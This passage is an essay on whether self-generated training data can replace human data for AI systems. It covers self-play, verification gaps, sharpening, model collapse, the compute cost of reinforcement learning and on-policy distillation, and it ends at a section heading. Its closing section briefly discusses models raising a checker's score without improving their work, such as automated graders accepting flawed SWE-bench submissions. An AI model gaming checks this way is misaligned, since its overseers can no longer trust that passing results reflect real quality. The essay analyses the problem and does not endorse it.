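The inequality holds for AlphaZero, but only in a sense that matters little to a player. The rules determine which moves win from any position, so someone who could calculate without limit would know those moves before training and learn nothing from it. Classical information theory treats a fact as known once other known facts imply it. By that standard, a beginner who has read the rules of chess knows as much about the game as a world champion.

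### From implied facts to usable ones

The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but few people could name them on sight. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn will find the first factor on the 24th try. Checking the answer takes one multiplication.

Computation can find a winning strategy that a game's rules don't state, using no data beyond those rules. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one, two or three counters can win at once. A player who faces four must leave one, two or three, so the opponent can win. A player who faces five, six or seven can leave four and win, but a player who faces eight must leave five, six or seven, so the opponent can win. The same reasoning, continued up to 21, shows that the player who always leaves a multiple of four wins,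 so the right first move is to take one counter.

No computer can work backwards through every position in chess or Go, but AlphaZero worked out some of the consequences of the rules by playing millions of games against itself.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much a learner with limited computation can get from data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible data X within a time limit T. For each program, they add its length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions. The best program, P\*, has the smallest total:

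P\* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The length of P\* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), which measures how much structure the learner can extract. The second part of the total is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures how much still looks random to that learner.

A million alternating zeros and ones have little epiplexity (learnable structure) or entropy (unpredictability), since a very short program predicts them perfectly. A million coin tosses also have little epiplexity, because no program can do better than guessing, but they have a million bits of entropy. English text has higher epiplexity because a long program that captures grammar and common knowledge predicts the text well enough to justify its length.

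The time limit explains how computation can add information. A pseudorandom generator, a program used in cryptography, can expand a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. By the classical measure, the output contains at most 256 bits of information plus the bits needed to describe the program. To an observer who cannot recover the key in the time available, it contains nearly a million. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that secure generators exist. They also prove that such output has almost no epiplexity, so a system can compute for a long time and produce almost nothing worth learning.

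To test this, they trained neural networks on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each switch on or off depending on their own state and that of their two neighbours. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. With a rule called 15, which produces repeating patterns, the networks quickly learned all there was to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, because they couldn't distinguish the results from random ones. With rule 54 they kept improving with more computation. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the amount of computation behind the data doesn't determine how much a learner can gain from it.

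Finzi and colleagues also found a case in which a learner with less computation needed a longer program. They compared networks that predicted the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly with networks that wrote out intermediate rows. With less computation, the direct networks did better, probably by learning patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks overtook them and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the networks could now apply the simple rule repeatedly. AlphaZero's large network makes sense for a similar reason. A player with unlimited computation would need only the rules and an exhaustive search, while a limited player needs many learned shortcuts.

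The same argument applies to human text. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to infer it from the clues. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the network. The network learned to estimate the hidden part from each sequence, which the program that generated the data never had to do. Imitating human writing may therefore require skills that the writers did not use.

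Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner absorbs, but that structure need not be true or useful, so a long, consistent work of fiction could have high epiplexity. The proof that high-epiplexity data exists guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which Finzi and colleagues call very modest. Their simpler method of estimating epiplexity from a training run is not rigorous and usually gives a figure several times higher than their stricter method.

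The measure also doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the two concern different quantities. An earlier measure, V-entropy, already allowed processing to increase the information available to a limited observer. Finzi and colleagues mainly add a way to separate learnable structure from apparent randomness. The more basic point about AlphaZero, that a limited player has to work out what the rules imply, doesn't depend on their measure.

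### Facts that someone has to observe

Computation can reveal only what the starting information implies. In mathematics and games, the axioms or rules imply the answers, and a computer program's code and input determine its output. But no rules that a developer can write down imply whether a drug lowers blood pressure or whether a customer wants a blue button, so someone has to find out by observation.

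Suppose a drug helps 60 of the 100 patients in a trial. The estimated rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A developer could build a simulator in which the drug helps 60% of patients and run it on a million simulated patients. The standard error would then appear to be 0.05 points, but by the data processing inequality, the simulated patients add no information about the drug beyond what the original hundred provided. If the true rate is 52%, the simulator will still produce 60%.

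A simulator built on existing knowledge can still be useful. An engineer who simulates a new bridge can learn that it would collapse, because the program combines known laws of mechanics with the measured strength of steel. The simulation works out consequences of earlier observations, much as self-play works out consequences of rules. It will be wrong wherever the program leaves out something that affects the real bridge.

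The boundary also depends on computation. A drug's effect may follow in principle from the laws of physics and a complete description of the patient's body, but nobody has that description or the computing power to use it, so in practice the effect has to be observed. This is why Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measurements such as heart rate, which provide facts the agent could not have computed.

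Even Go includes both kinds of fact. The rules determine which move is best, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at choosing it. But the network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves, which the rules don't determine. On the fourth premise, then, self-generated experience can extend skill beyond the human level where rules or a faithful simulator imply the answers, but elsewhere it has to include contact with the world.

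### When checking is easier than answering

Language models often have no game rules to check their answers against, but a model can still improve its answers if it judges them better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this advantage in *Mind the Gap* and called it the generation-verification gap. They had a model answer a question many times and score its own answers, then kept only the high-scoring answers. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

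Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct ones and 30 wrong ones. Accuracy among the kept answers is therefore about 52%, and the gap is about 12 percentage points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

Song and colleagues collected 128 answers to each question from models of several sizes. The results below are for two Qwen2 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia questions and 4-by-4 sudoku. A sudoku solver has to find the missing numbers, but a judge only has to check each row, column and block for repeats.

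| Task and model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| Trivia, 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| Sudoku, 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Sudoku, 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The trivia result fits the distinction between observed and implied facts. A model that has never read who won an election cannot work it out by checking its own guess. A sudoku grid does imply its solution, and filtering roughly tripled the larger model's accuracy. Checking a sudoku is simple, but the smaller model gained nothing, so an easy check only helps a model that can carry it out. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size at which checking begins to help has probably changed since.

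The gains also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers to school-level mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size they tried. Single attempts became more accurate, but the models solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts, probably because they had settled on wrong answers to some questions. In two of the models, part of the first round's gain came only from putting answers in the required format.

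### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain such gains without assuming that the model creates new information. A model may contain knowledge that does not appear in its usual answers. They use the term "sharpening" for training a model towards the answers it already rates most highly. In the simplest form, an answer's rating is the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

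A model that writes one word at a time can miss the answer it gives the highest probability. Suppose it gives a 60% chance to starting with "A" and a 40% chance to starting with "B". After "A", three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After "B", one continuation has a 90% chance, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely word at each step starts with "A" and ends up with a 20% answer. The model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can take an impractical amount of computation. Sharpening does some of this search during training so that the model no longer has to do it for each new question.

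How much sampling this takes depends on how often the original model produces its own best answer. Huang and colleagues measure this by coverage, the average of 1/π(y\*), where π(y\*) is the probability that the model produces its best answer y\*. If that probability is 36%, coverage is about 3, and if it is one in a million, coverage is a million. They prove that a method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to coverage. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can avoid the limit for some kinds of model.

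Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from a model and trained it on the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Compared with picking the most likely word at each step, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% in relative terms on a set of competition mathematics problems, but by only 2% on school-level problems. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they are somewhat better than a developer could expect.

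Sharpening can also make a model worse. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so the procedure sometimes favoured answers that skipped the reasoning. A model that is confident in a wrong answer will become more confident in it, because nothing outside the model corrects it. AlphaZero did have an outside correction, because the rules determined who won each game.

### Amplification and distillation

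Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared AlphaGo Zero with a more general method in the essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). Amplification means using a fast model many times to produce a better answer than it could give at once. Distillation means training a new fast model to give that better answer immediately. If M is the model, each round has the form

M_next = Distil(Amplify(M))

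In AlphaGo Zero, the fast model is the network, the amplifier is the tree search, and distillation is the training that moves the network's first guesses towards the search's results. The system receives no outside data about Go, but each round adds computation and saves part of the result in the network.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) applies the idea to tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method breaks a hard problem into easier ones and combines their solutions into a training signal. For example, a model that can judge one page of a contract could examine all 300 pages separately, then compare its notes to find conflicting clauses. A new model trained on the results could learn to spot such conflicts in one reading.

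The loop improves a model only if longer thinking gives better answers. In a reply to Christiano, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) observes that people understand the tree search in AlphaGo but have no equally well-understood procedure for thinking longer about a business plan.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can make it worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model makes nine independent attempts and takes the more common answer. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time, and training on it will improve the model. If each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 27% of the time, and the same training will make the model worse. Repeating the process widens the gap between the two cases. This may explain why the models that Song and colleagues trained became more accurate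 overall but lost the ability to solve certain problems.

### Model collapse

The best-known evidence against training on a model's own output comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) considered what would happen if language models wrote much of the text on the internet and later models learned from it. They found that indiscriminate training on such text causes irreversible defects, beginning with the loss of rare material, and called this process model collapse. A collapsed model still works, but according to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, its responses drift further and further from the original data.

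Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose a dialect word appears in one document in a hundred, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If the model writes 100 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If none does, a new model trained only on those documents will never use it, and neither will any later model in the chain. As in the coin toss example, processing cannot restore lost information about the source.

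One remedy is to keep the original data. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 100 measurements with a typical spread of 7 cm. Its estimate will typically be off by about 0.7 cm. If each new model learns only from 100 heights that the previous model generated, the errors accumulate, and after 100 generations the estimate will typically be off by 7 cm. If each model instead trains on all the heights so far, including the real ones, the typical error is only about 0.9 cm, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. This works only if developers still have the real data and do not let synthetic data swamp it. It limits the damage but never makes the estimate more accurate than the first one.

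Another remedy is to filter the model's output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting synthetic data by verification can prevent collapse and let developers keep benefiting as they add more. The filter doesn't have to be perfect. If a checker accepts a fraction *a* of correct answers and a fraction *b* of wrong ones, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *a*/*b*. With acceptance rates of 80% and 50%, the odds improve by a factor of 1.6. If *a* equals *b*, the filter does nothing, and if *a* is smaller than *b*, it speeds up the decline. Even if *a*/*b* is above 1 overall, a checker that always accepts one particular mistake will make that mistake more common in every round.

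AlphaGo Zero could discard its early games without collapsing because its knowledge of Go came from the rules, which it applied again in every game, rather than from those early games. Gizmodo's *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self-Destruct, Experts Warn* quotes Shumailov describing collapse as a result of "indiscriminate training on synthetic data", and AlphaGo Zero's training was not indiscriminate.

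Even a perfect checker does not preserve variety in a model's solutions. If a model solves a type of equation by one method 95% of the time and by another 5% of the time, a checker that accepts both will not stop the rarer method from disappearing by chance. The model can still solve those equations, but it may later meet a problem that only the rarer method can solve.

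## Efficiency gain or compute in place of human data

Computers can work out what rules imply, but every game and every attempt takes computation. With a fixed stock of chips, the value of the unlimited experience in the first premise therefore depends on how much computation it takes to generate and how much a model learns from it.

### How much experience the estimate requires

The largest data row in Davidson and Houlden's estimate assumes that a machine could use the brain's 1e24 FLOP to train a smaller network on far more data. The optimal network for that budget would have about 9e10 parameters (from 6 × N × 20N = 1e24) and need about 1.8e12 data points, about 1,800 times as many as they assume for a person.

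This arithmetic is only illustrative, because the 20:1 ratio may not fit brains. If it did, the saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden cite would let a network match the brain with about 3e19 FLOP. At 20 data points per parameter, it would have roughly 500 million parameters, a third as many as the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-2 struggled to keep a story consistent for a page, so it is hard to believe that a smaller network could learn everything a human expert knows.

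The comparison is difficult partly because a "data point" is one token for a language model but a whole second of seeing, hearing and moving for a person. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second. By age 12, a child would have received about 15 times as much information through the eyes as the largest text collections for open models contain, though much of it is repetitive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the right figure is 100 billion, the shortfall is a factor of 18 instead of 1,800.

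### What generating it costs

A network uses about 2N FLOP to read or write one token. Learning from a token takes about 6N, because training also has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. If a developer generates k tokens for each one the model trains on, the computation per trained token rises from 6N to (6 + 2k)N. Compared with training on data that already exists, the cost grows by a factor of

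(6 + 2k) / 6 = 1 + k/3

The table shows how this reduces what a learner could do with the brain's budget of 1e24 FLOP.

| Tokens generated per token trained on (k) | Cost compared with existing data | Best network size | Data points it trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 9.1e10 | 1.8e12 |
| 1 | 1.3x | 7.9e10 | 1.6e12 |
| 10 | 4.3x | 4.4e10 | 8.8e11 |
| 100 | 34x | 1.6e10 | 3.1e11 |

At k = 100, self-generated data reduces total computation only if it cuts the computation needed for learning by more than a factor of 34.

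The value of k depends on the method. When a developer trains only on successful attempts, k is about 10 at a pass rate of 10% and about 100 at 1%. GRPO also learns from failures, but at a pass rate of 1% with groups of sixteen, most groups provide no training signal, and it would generate about seven tokens for each useful one. AlphaGo Zero's search evaluated more than 1,000 positions for each position in its training data.

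The formula leaves out the compute used to check attempts and write tasks. Running a short test takes little compute, but if a second model of the same size has to read and judge every attempt, the total rises to (6 + 4k)N per trained token. At k = 100, that is 68 times the compute needed to train on existing data. For AlphaProof, writing the tasks took more compute than learning from them.

Generating text also takes more chip time per FLOP than reading it. When a model reads existing text, a chip can process many tokens at once. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip must repeatedly fetch the network's parameters from memory while doing little arithmetic with them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that attempts therefore take considerably more chip time than reading. If chips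 did arithmetic at a quarter of their training speed while generating, the 34-fold compute at k = 100 would become about 134-fold in chip time.

A developer can recover some of this by reusing data. According to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text. If the same were true of attempts, the factor at k = 100 would fall from 34 to about 9. But Millidge notes that reinforcement learning in language models becomes unstable when attempts come from even a slightly older version of the model. Earlier Atari-playing programs could learn from large stores of old play without this problem.

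Developers can also reuse a dataset to train many later models. Generating 100 tokens for each of the 1.8e12 data points above, with a network of 9e10 parameters, would take about 3.3e25 FLOP. That is 33 times the brain's budget, but only 0.3% of the 1e28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for training the first AI able to automate AI research. A developer could easily generate such a dataset once. But a stored dataset does not improve with the learner, so a stronger model would eventually need new experience.

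### What an attempt teaches

So far the arithmetic has treated a self-generated token as worth the same as a token of text. A pass-or-fail score contains much less information. For a task with pass rate p, the average information in the score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries, on average, 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, whether the attempt was one line or a million tokens long.

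The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with ordinary text in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 could carry up to about 16 bits. Most words are fairly predictable from what comes before, so Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of its training. A long reasoning attempt uses more than 10,000 tokens and yields at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt might use a million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning supplies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than training on ordinary text.

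If all bits were equally useful, pass-or-fail scores could not supply the missing data in Davidson and Houlden's estimate. The missing 1.8e12 tokens contain about 5.5e12 bits, at 3 bits each. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit, so collecting that many bits from 10,000-token attempts would take at least 5.5e16 tokens. Generating those tokens with a 9e10-parameter network would take 1e28 FLOP, 10,000 times the brain's budget.

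Patel reaches a similar view by a different argument. He describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, in which a developer uses a lot of computation and a checker to find good attempts, then trains the model to reproduce them. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO may have a model attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. Developers also pay experts in many fields for examples that get the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. Patel cites job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings.

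But some bits are much more useful than others. Ord says that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has very little value. He adds that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it learns, and that scores for partial success could raise them.

Millidge bases his reply to Ord and Patel on this difference. Predicting text gives a model many bits, but most of them concern details that don't affect whether it can do a given task. A pass or a failure gives only one bit, but it is about exactly what the developer wants. As evidence, he points to training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation provides a signal on every token, so if the number of bits were what mattered, it should do far better than reinforcement learning on the same attempts,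 but in practice it does worse.

A small amount of feedback was enough to raise R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME about fivefold. Checking whether its answers were correct provided at most one bit for each of its 5.3 million attempts, or at most about 0.7 megabytes in total. At 3 bits per token, the text used to train its base model provided about 5.5 terabytes, some eight million times as much.

Millidge overstates the case when he calls the single bit "all signal", because GRPO also rewards the wrong steps in a successful attempt, and this error averages out only over many attempts. But he accepts the most important part of Ord's argument, because he thinks reinforcement learning can only make changes that need few bits. It can turn a model that sometimes solves equations into one that usually does, but it could not teach a model English from nothing. Developers therefore first train the model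 on text that resembles the target task, a stage they call mid-training. On this view, the few bits are valuable because the model has already learned the rest from human text.

Researchers also disagree about how much more reinforcement learning can achieve. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute per question. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that such estimates rest on little data and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

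### Getting more from each attempt

Millidge's argument concerns the value of a bit, but developers can also get more bits from each attempt. One way is to have a stronger model grade every token. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt, and a teacher model then reads it and calculates how probable each token would have been if the teacher had been writing. The score for a token x is

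log π_teacher(x) − log π_student(x)

Suppose the student chose a word that it had given a probability of 40%, and the teacher gives the same word 5%. The score is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1, and training makes that word less likely. If the student had given it 30% and the teacher 60%, the score would be +0.7. Because each word gets its own score, a student that makes one mistake on page two can learn where the mistake was, which a single failing score at the end would not show.

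Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites a comparison of two methods by Alibaba's Qwen3 team. Both started from the same kind of model, which had already been trained on a teacher's written solutions.

| Method | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

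Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, then ran its own version and raised a small model's score on the same contest from 60% to 70%. It estimates that this took 9 times less computation than having the model imitate more of the teacher's solutions if those solutions already exist, and 30 times less if the teacher has to write them. Both figures rely on extrapolation, because the company did not run the longer imitation training.

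None of these savings includes the compute used to train the teacher. Training a 32-billion-parameter teacher on 36 trillion tokens, the figure the LessWrong essay gives for Qwen3, would take about 7e24 FLOP, some 40,000 times what the distillation itself used. That compute is easy to justify when one teacher trains many students, but the method mostly passes on skill that the teacher already has, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

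Self-distillation avoids this by using the model as its own teacher, with extra information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SDPO. The model writes a program, and running it might produce an error message showing the line where the program divided by zero. The same model then rereads its program with the error message in view and recalculates the probability of each token. Tokens that are now less likely get a negative score. In one example, the researchers asked for all the numbers from 1 to n, then told the model not to include n. When the model reread its answer, it lowered the probability of only a few tokens, around the error.

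On a set of programming problems, SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts and eventually reached 48.8%, compared with GRPO's 41.2%. On very hard problems, it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Unlike GRPO, it can learn from error messages before any attempt has passed. It adds little computation because the model only has to reread what it wrote. If a developer could cut k from 100 to 25 in this way, the generation formula would give a compute factor of 9 instead of 34.

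SDPO's gains varied by task and model size. When the checker returned only a score, SDPO used successful attempts as hints for the failed ones and averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. But after five hours of training on biology questions, the GRPO models were about three percentage points ahead. Larger models gained more from SDPO than smaller ones, probably because they were better at spotting their own mistakes.

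*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea when the only feedback is pass or fail. Its main phase needs one attempt per question, whereas GRPO usually uses eight or more, according to *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. Before that phase, the method still needs several attempts per question to collect examples of successful revisions.

Token-by-token feedback works less well on long tasks. When a model repairs software, the result may depend on a few decisions, such as which file to open or when to stop. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports that token-level distillation spread its signal over many unimportant tokens and could not replace scores for each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) reports that such methods can miss the delayed effects of an early decision and their updates do not always increase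 the reward.

Scoring each step is a compromise between scoring every token and scoring only the result. Pass-or-fail judgements on 50 steps could provide up to 50 bits, while a single judgement of the result provides at most 1. A proof assistant can judge steps reliably. For most other work, a model would have to judge whether each step helped, and its mistakes would become part of the training signal.

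### Practising in a learned simulator

A system can also need less real experience if it learns a world model and practises inside it. EfficientZero V2, a descendant of AlphaZero, learns to predict how a game will respond to its actions, searches through imagined moves, and re-examines past play as its predictions improve. The LessWrong essay reports that after about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, the system had a median score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43, on a scale where a human tester scores 1. It beat the human on 15 games, but on Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored about 100 points to the human's 70,000.

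Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It built a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practised in it. It did much better than earlier systems that learned from 100 times as much recorded data.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the essay disputes, objects to counting only real experience. He imagines someone showing that AlphaZero needed just 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head". He would find that interesting, but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He is right on the strict definition of sample efficiency, because the system still learns from each imagined game. Practising in a world model reduces the need for real experience, which matters a great deal when that experience is slow or expensive to collect,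 but it does not necessarily reduce computation.

Mathematics and programming may gain little from learned simulators. A proof assistant or a Python interpreter already gives the exact result, usually with less computation than a neural network would need to predict it. A learned simulator is more likely to be useful when each real test takes hours, as when an AI researcher has to train a network to find out whether an idea works.

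According to the essay, most future gains in sample efficiency will probably require more computation per real example. In one case, a model wrote new documents based on pairs of related texts in its own training data. Later models trained on a mixture of the real and generated text got up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought, but generating the documents took extra computation.

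In some exceptions, generated data saves both human data and computation. Lee and colleagues trained a network on 160 million tokens generated by cellular automata before training it on any language. The network then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and did better than a network first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The automata took almost no computation to run, but the overall saving was only about 0.2 orders of magnitude.

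### Whether people really learn from less

Patel and the LessWrong essay disagree about how large the human advantage is. Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, close to a million times as many. The essay argues that most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons. For example, it describes a new driver as someone with nearly two decades of general training who needs only a little more practice.

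The essay supports this with an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2, and explored almost at random. Much of a person's speed on a new game therefore comes from what they already know about the world.

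Some people also count billions of years of evolution as training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Its roughly three billion letters take up less than a gigabyte, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied the goals and settings with which each brain learns. On that view, evolution is comparable to the research behind KataGo's training methods. But childhood should count as training, because it changes the same brain that later learns to drive.

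Counting what people learn in childhood does not remove the whole difference between people and models. Patel points out that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas a trained language model may need examples from hundreds of experts to master a new skill. The essay replies that models can also learn quickly, for instance by using an unfamiliar notation after one example. Both seem correct, but they concern different kinds of learning. A model can use information given in a conversation, but changing its parameters so that it keeps the skill usually takes far more data.

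People also dispute whether to include sensory input in the comparison. If a child's visual experience counts as data, the gap shrinks or even reverses. But Patel and Byrnes both point out that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so most of that data can't be essential.

Larger networks also need less data, and the brain has more synapses than any current model has parameters. The Chinchilla study describes a model's error as

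L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. In a well-proportioned model these two terms are of similar size. Even an infinitely large network would remove only the first of them, and Patel calculates that this would reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten. Size could therefore explain one order of magnitude of the gap, but not five or six, unless brains follow a different rule.

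Byrnes proposes a comparison that holds experience fixed. An algorithm would get 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car. He says no known algorithm would learn to drive like a person. In reply, the essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 would manage it after about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either test.

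This dispute matters less to the compute question than it may seem. A self-driving car's network must be small enough to run on its onboard computer, so the developer compensates with more driving data. A machine that needs a thousand times more data than a person could still use less computation if its network is small enough and the data takes little computation to produce.

### Substitution or software progress

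On one view, self-generated experience replaces human data with compute. If a developer runs out of expert solutions and uses ten times as many chips to generate attempts, the model may be better, but the developer has not become more efficient. Developers would have no extra chips in a software intelligence explosion, and Davidson and Houlden accept that good data may take a lot of compute to generate.

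Researchers may also have missed the substitution in past measurements. Epoch AI notes in an essay on software progress that they usually count only the compute used to train the final model and leave out the larger model that produced its data. Some apparent software progress therefore comes from compute they didn't count. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of an earlier language model's ability with 3% of the training compute, but only because someone had already trained the earlier model.

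The other position is that better ways of generating experience and learning from it are software progress. Davidson and Houlden define software to include data as well as algorithms, so a method that produces better data from the same chips counts. Epoch AI's essay attributes much of recent software progress to better data and suggests that better environments for reinforcement learning might be enough to drive an explosion. But its author became less confident that one would happen, because other gains seem to depend on training at ever larger scales.

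The two positions describe different changes: running the same method for longer substitutes compute for human data, while changing the method is an efficiency gain if the same skill then takes less computation, including the computation for generating and checking training data. KataGo's saving of 1.7 orders of magnitude meets this definition. SDPO's fourfold saving in attempts is about 0.6 of an order of magnitude, and on-policy distillation's tenfold saving is larger but excludes the computation spent on the teacher. These gains are real but smaller than the 2 to 8.5 orders of magnitude that the three data rows contribute to Davidson and Houlden's raw range.

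Self-generated experience could contribute to all three of those rows.

| Data row | What self-generated experience could supply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More data (10–100,000x) | As many attempts as the compute budget allows | Generation cost, and little information per attempt |
| More relevant data (3–10x) | Practice on tasks the model sometimes fails | Gaps in the system's own supply of tasks |
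| Better data (3–300x) | Examples of performance above the human level | A reliable checker |

Self-generated experience should not get an eighth row with its own multiplier, because that would count the same gain twice. The three rows already assume that the learner has abundant, relevant and excellent data, and self-generated experience is one way of providing it. Similarly, a method such as SDPO that learns more from each attempt belongs under the row for a better learning algorithm, so a forecaster should not also credit its savings to the data.

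The compute used to generate data should be subtracted from the gains in these rows. At k = 100 it removes 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would reduce their combined contribution from 2–8.5 to 0.5–7 if all of it were attributed to the learner. Sharing the data among many models would reduce the deduction, while slow generation and compute-intensive checking would increase it. At the low end, the relevance and quality rows together offer only a ninefold gain, so a system that generated 100 tokens for every one it used, and gained nothing else, would use almost four times as much compute as before.

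## Tasks without a reliable checker

A program that plays Go or proves theorems can practise for as long as it has chips, because a computer can score every attempt. Most paid work has no such scorer. For that work, the third premise, that a checker can score self-generated experience without humans, holds only if developers can find a substitute scorer that keeps working after a model has trained against it for thousands of steps.

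### What makes a task checkable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five helpful properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. The last is often unnecessary because averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also gives a graded score.

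His list leaves out resistance to gaming. A score may track quality well on the answers people normally write, yet be easy to raise without improving the answers once a model is trained to maximize it. The table applies five criteria: agreed standards, speed, low cost, low noise and resistance to gaming.

| Task | Possible checker | What fails first |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A proof assistant | Nothing, if the formal statement is right |
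| A software feature | Automated tests | Resistance to gaming |
| A drug candidate | A clinical trial | Speed and cost |
| A business strategy | Several years of profits | Low noise, then speed |
| An essay | A panel of readers | Agreed standards |

Software tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong or unusable. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay sceptical of a sudden leap to superintelligence, cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench submissions that automatic graders accept.

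Yearly results are a noisy measure of a business strategy because a company can have a good year by luck. If a better strategy raised the chance of a profitable year from 50% to 60%, a standard statistical test would need nearly 200 years of results to detect the difference reliably. Readers may disagree about what makes an essay good, and even the criteria they agree on can be slow to check. Jason Wei points out that verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

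People can make some tasks easier to check by preparing materials such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. Once people have done this difficult work, the check can run without them.

### Why stronger training makes a flaw costlier

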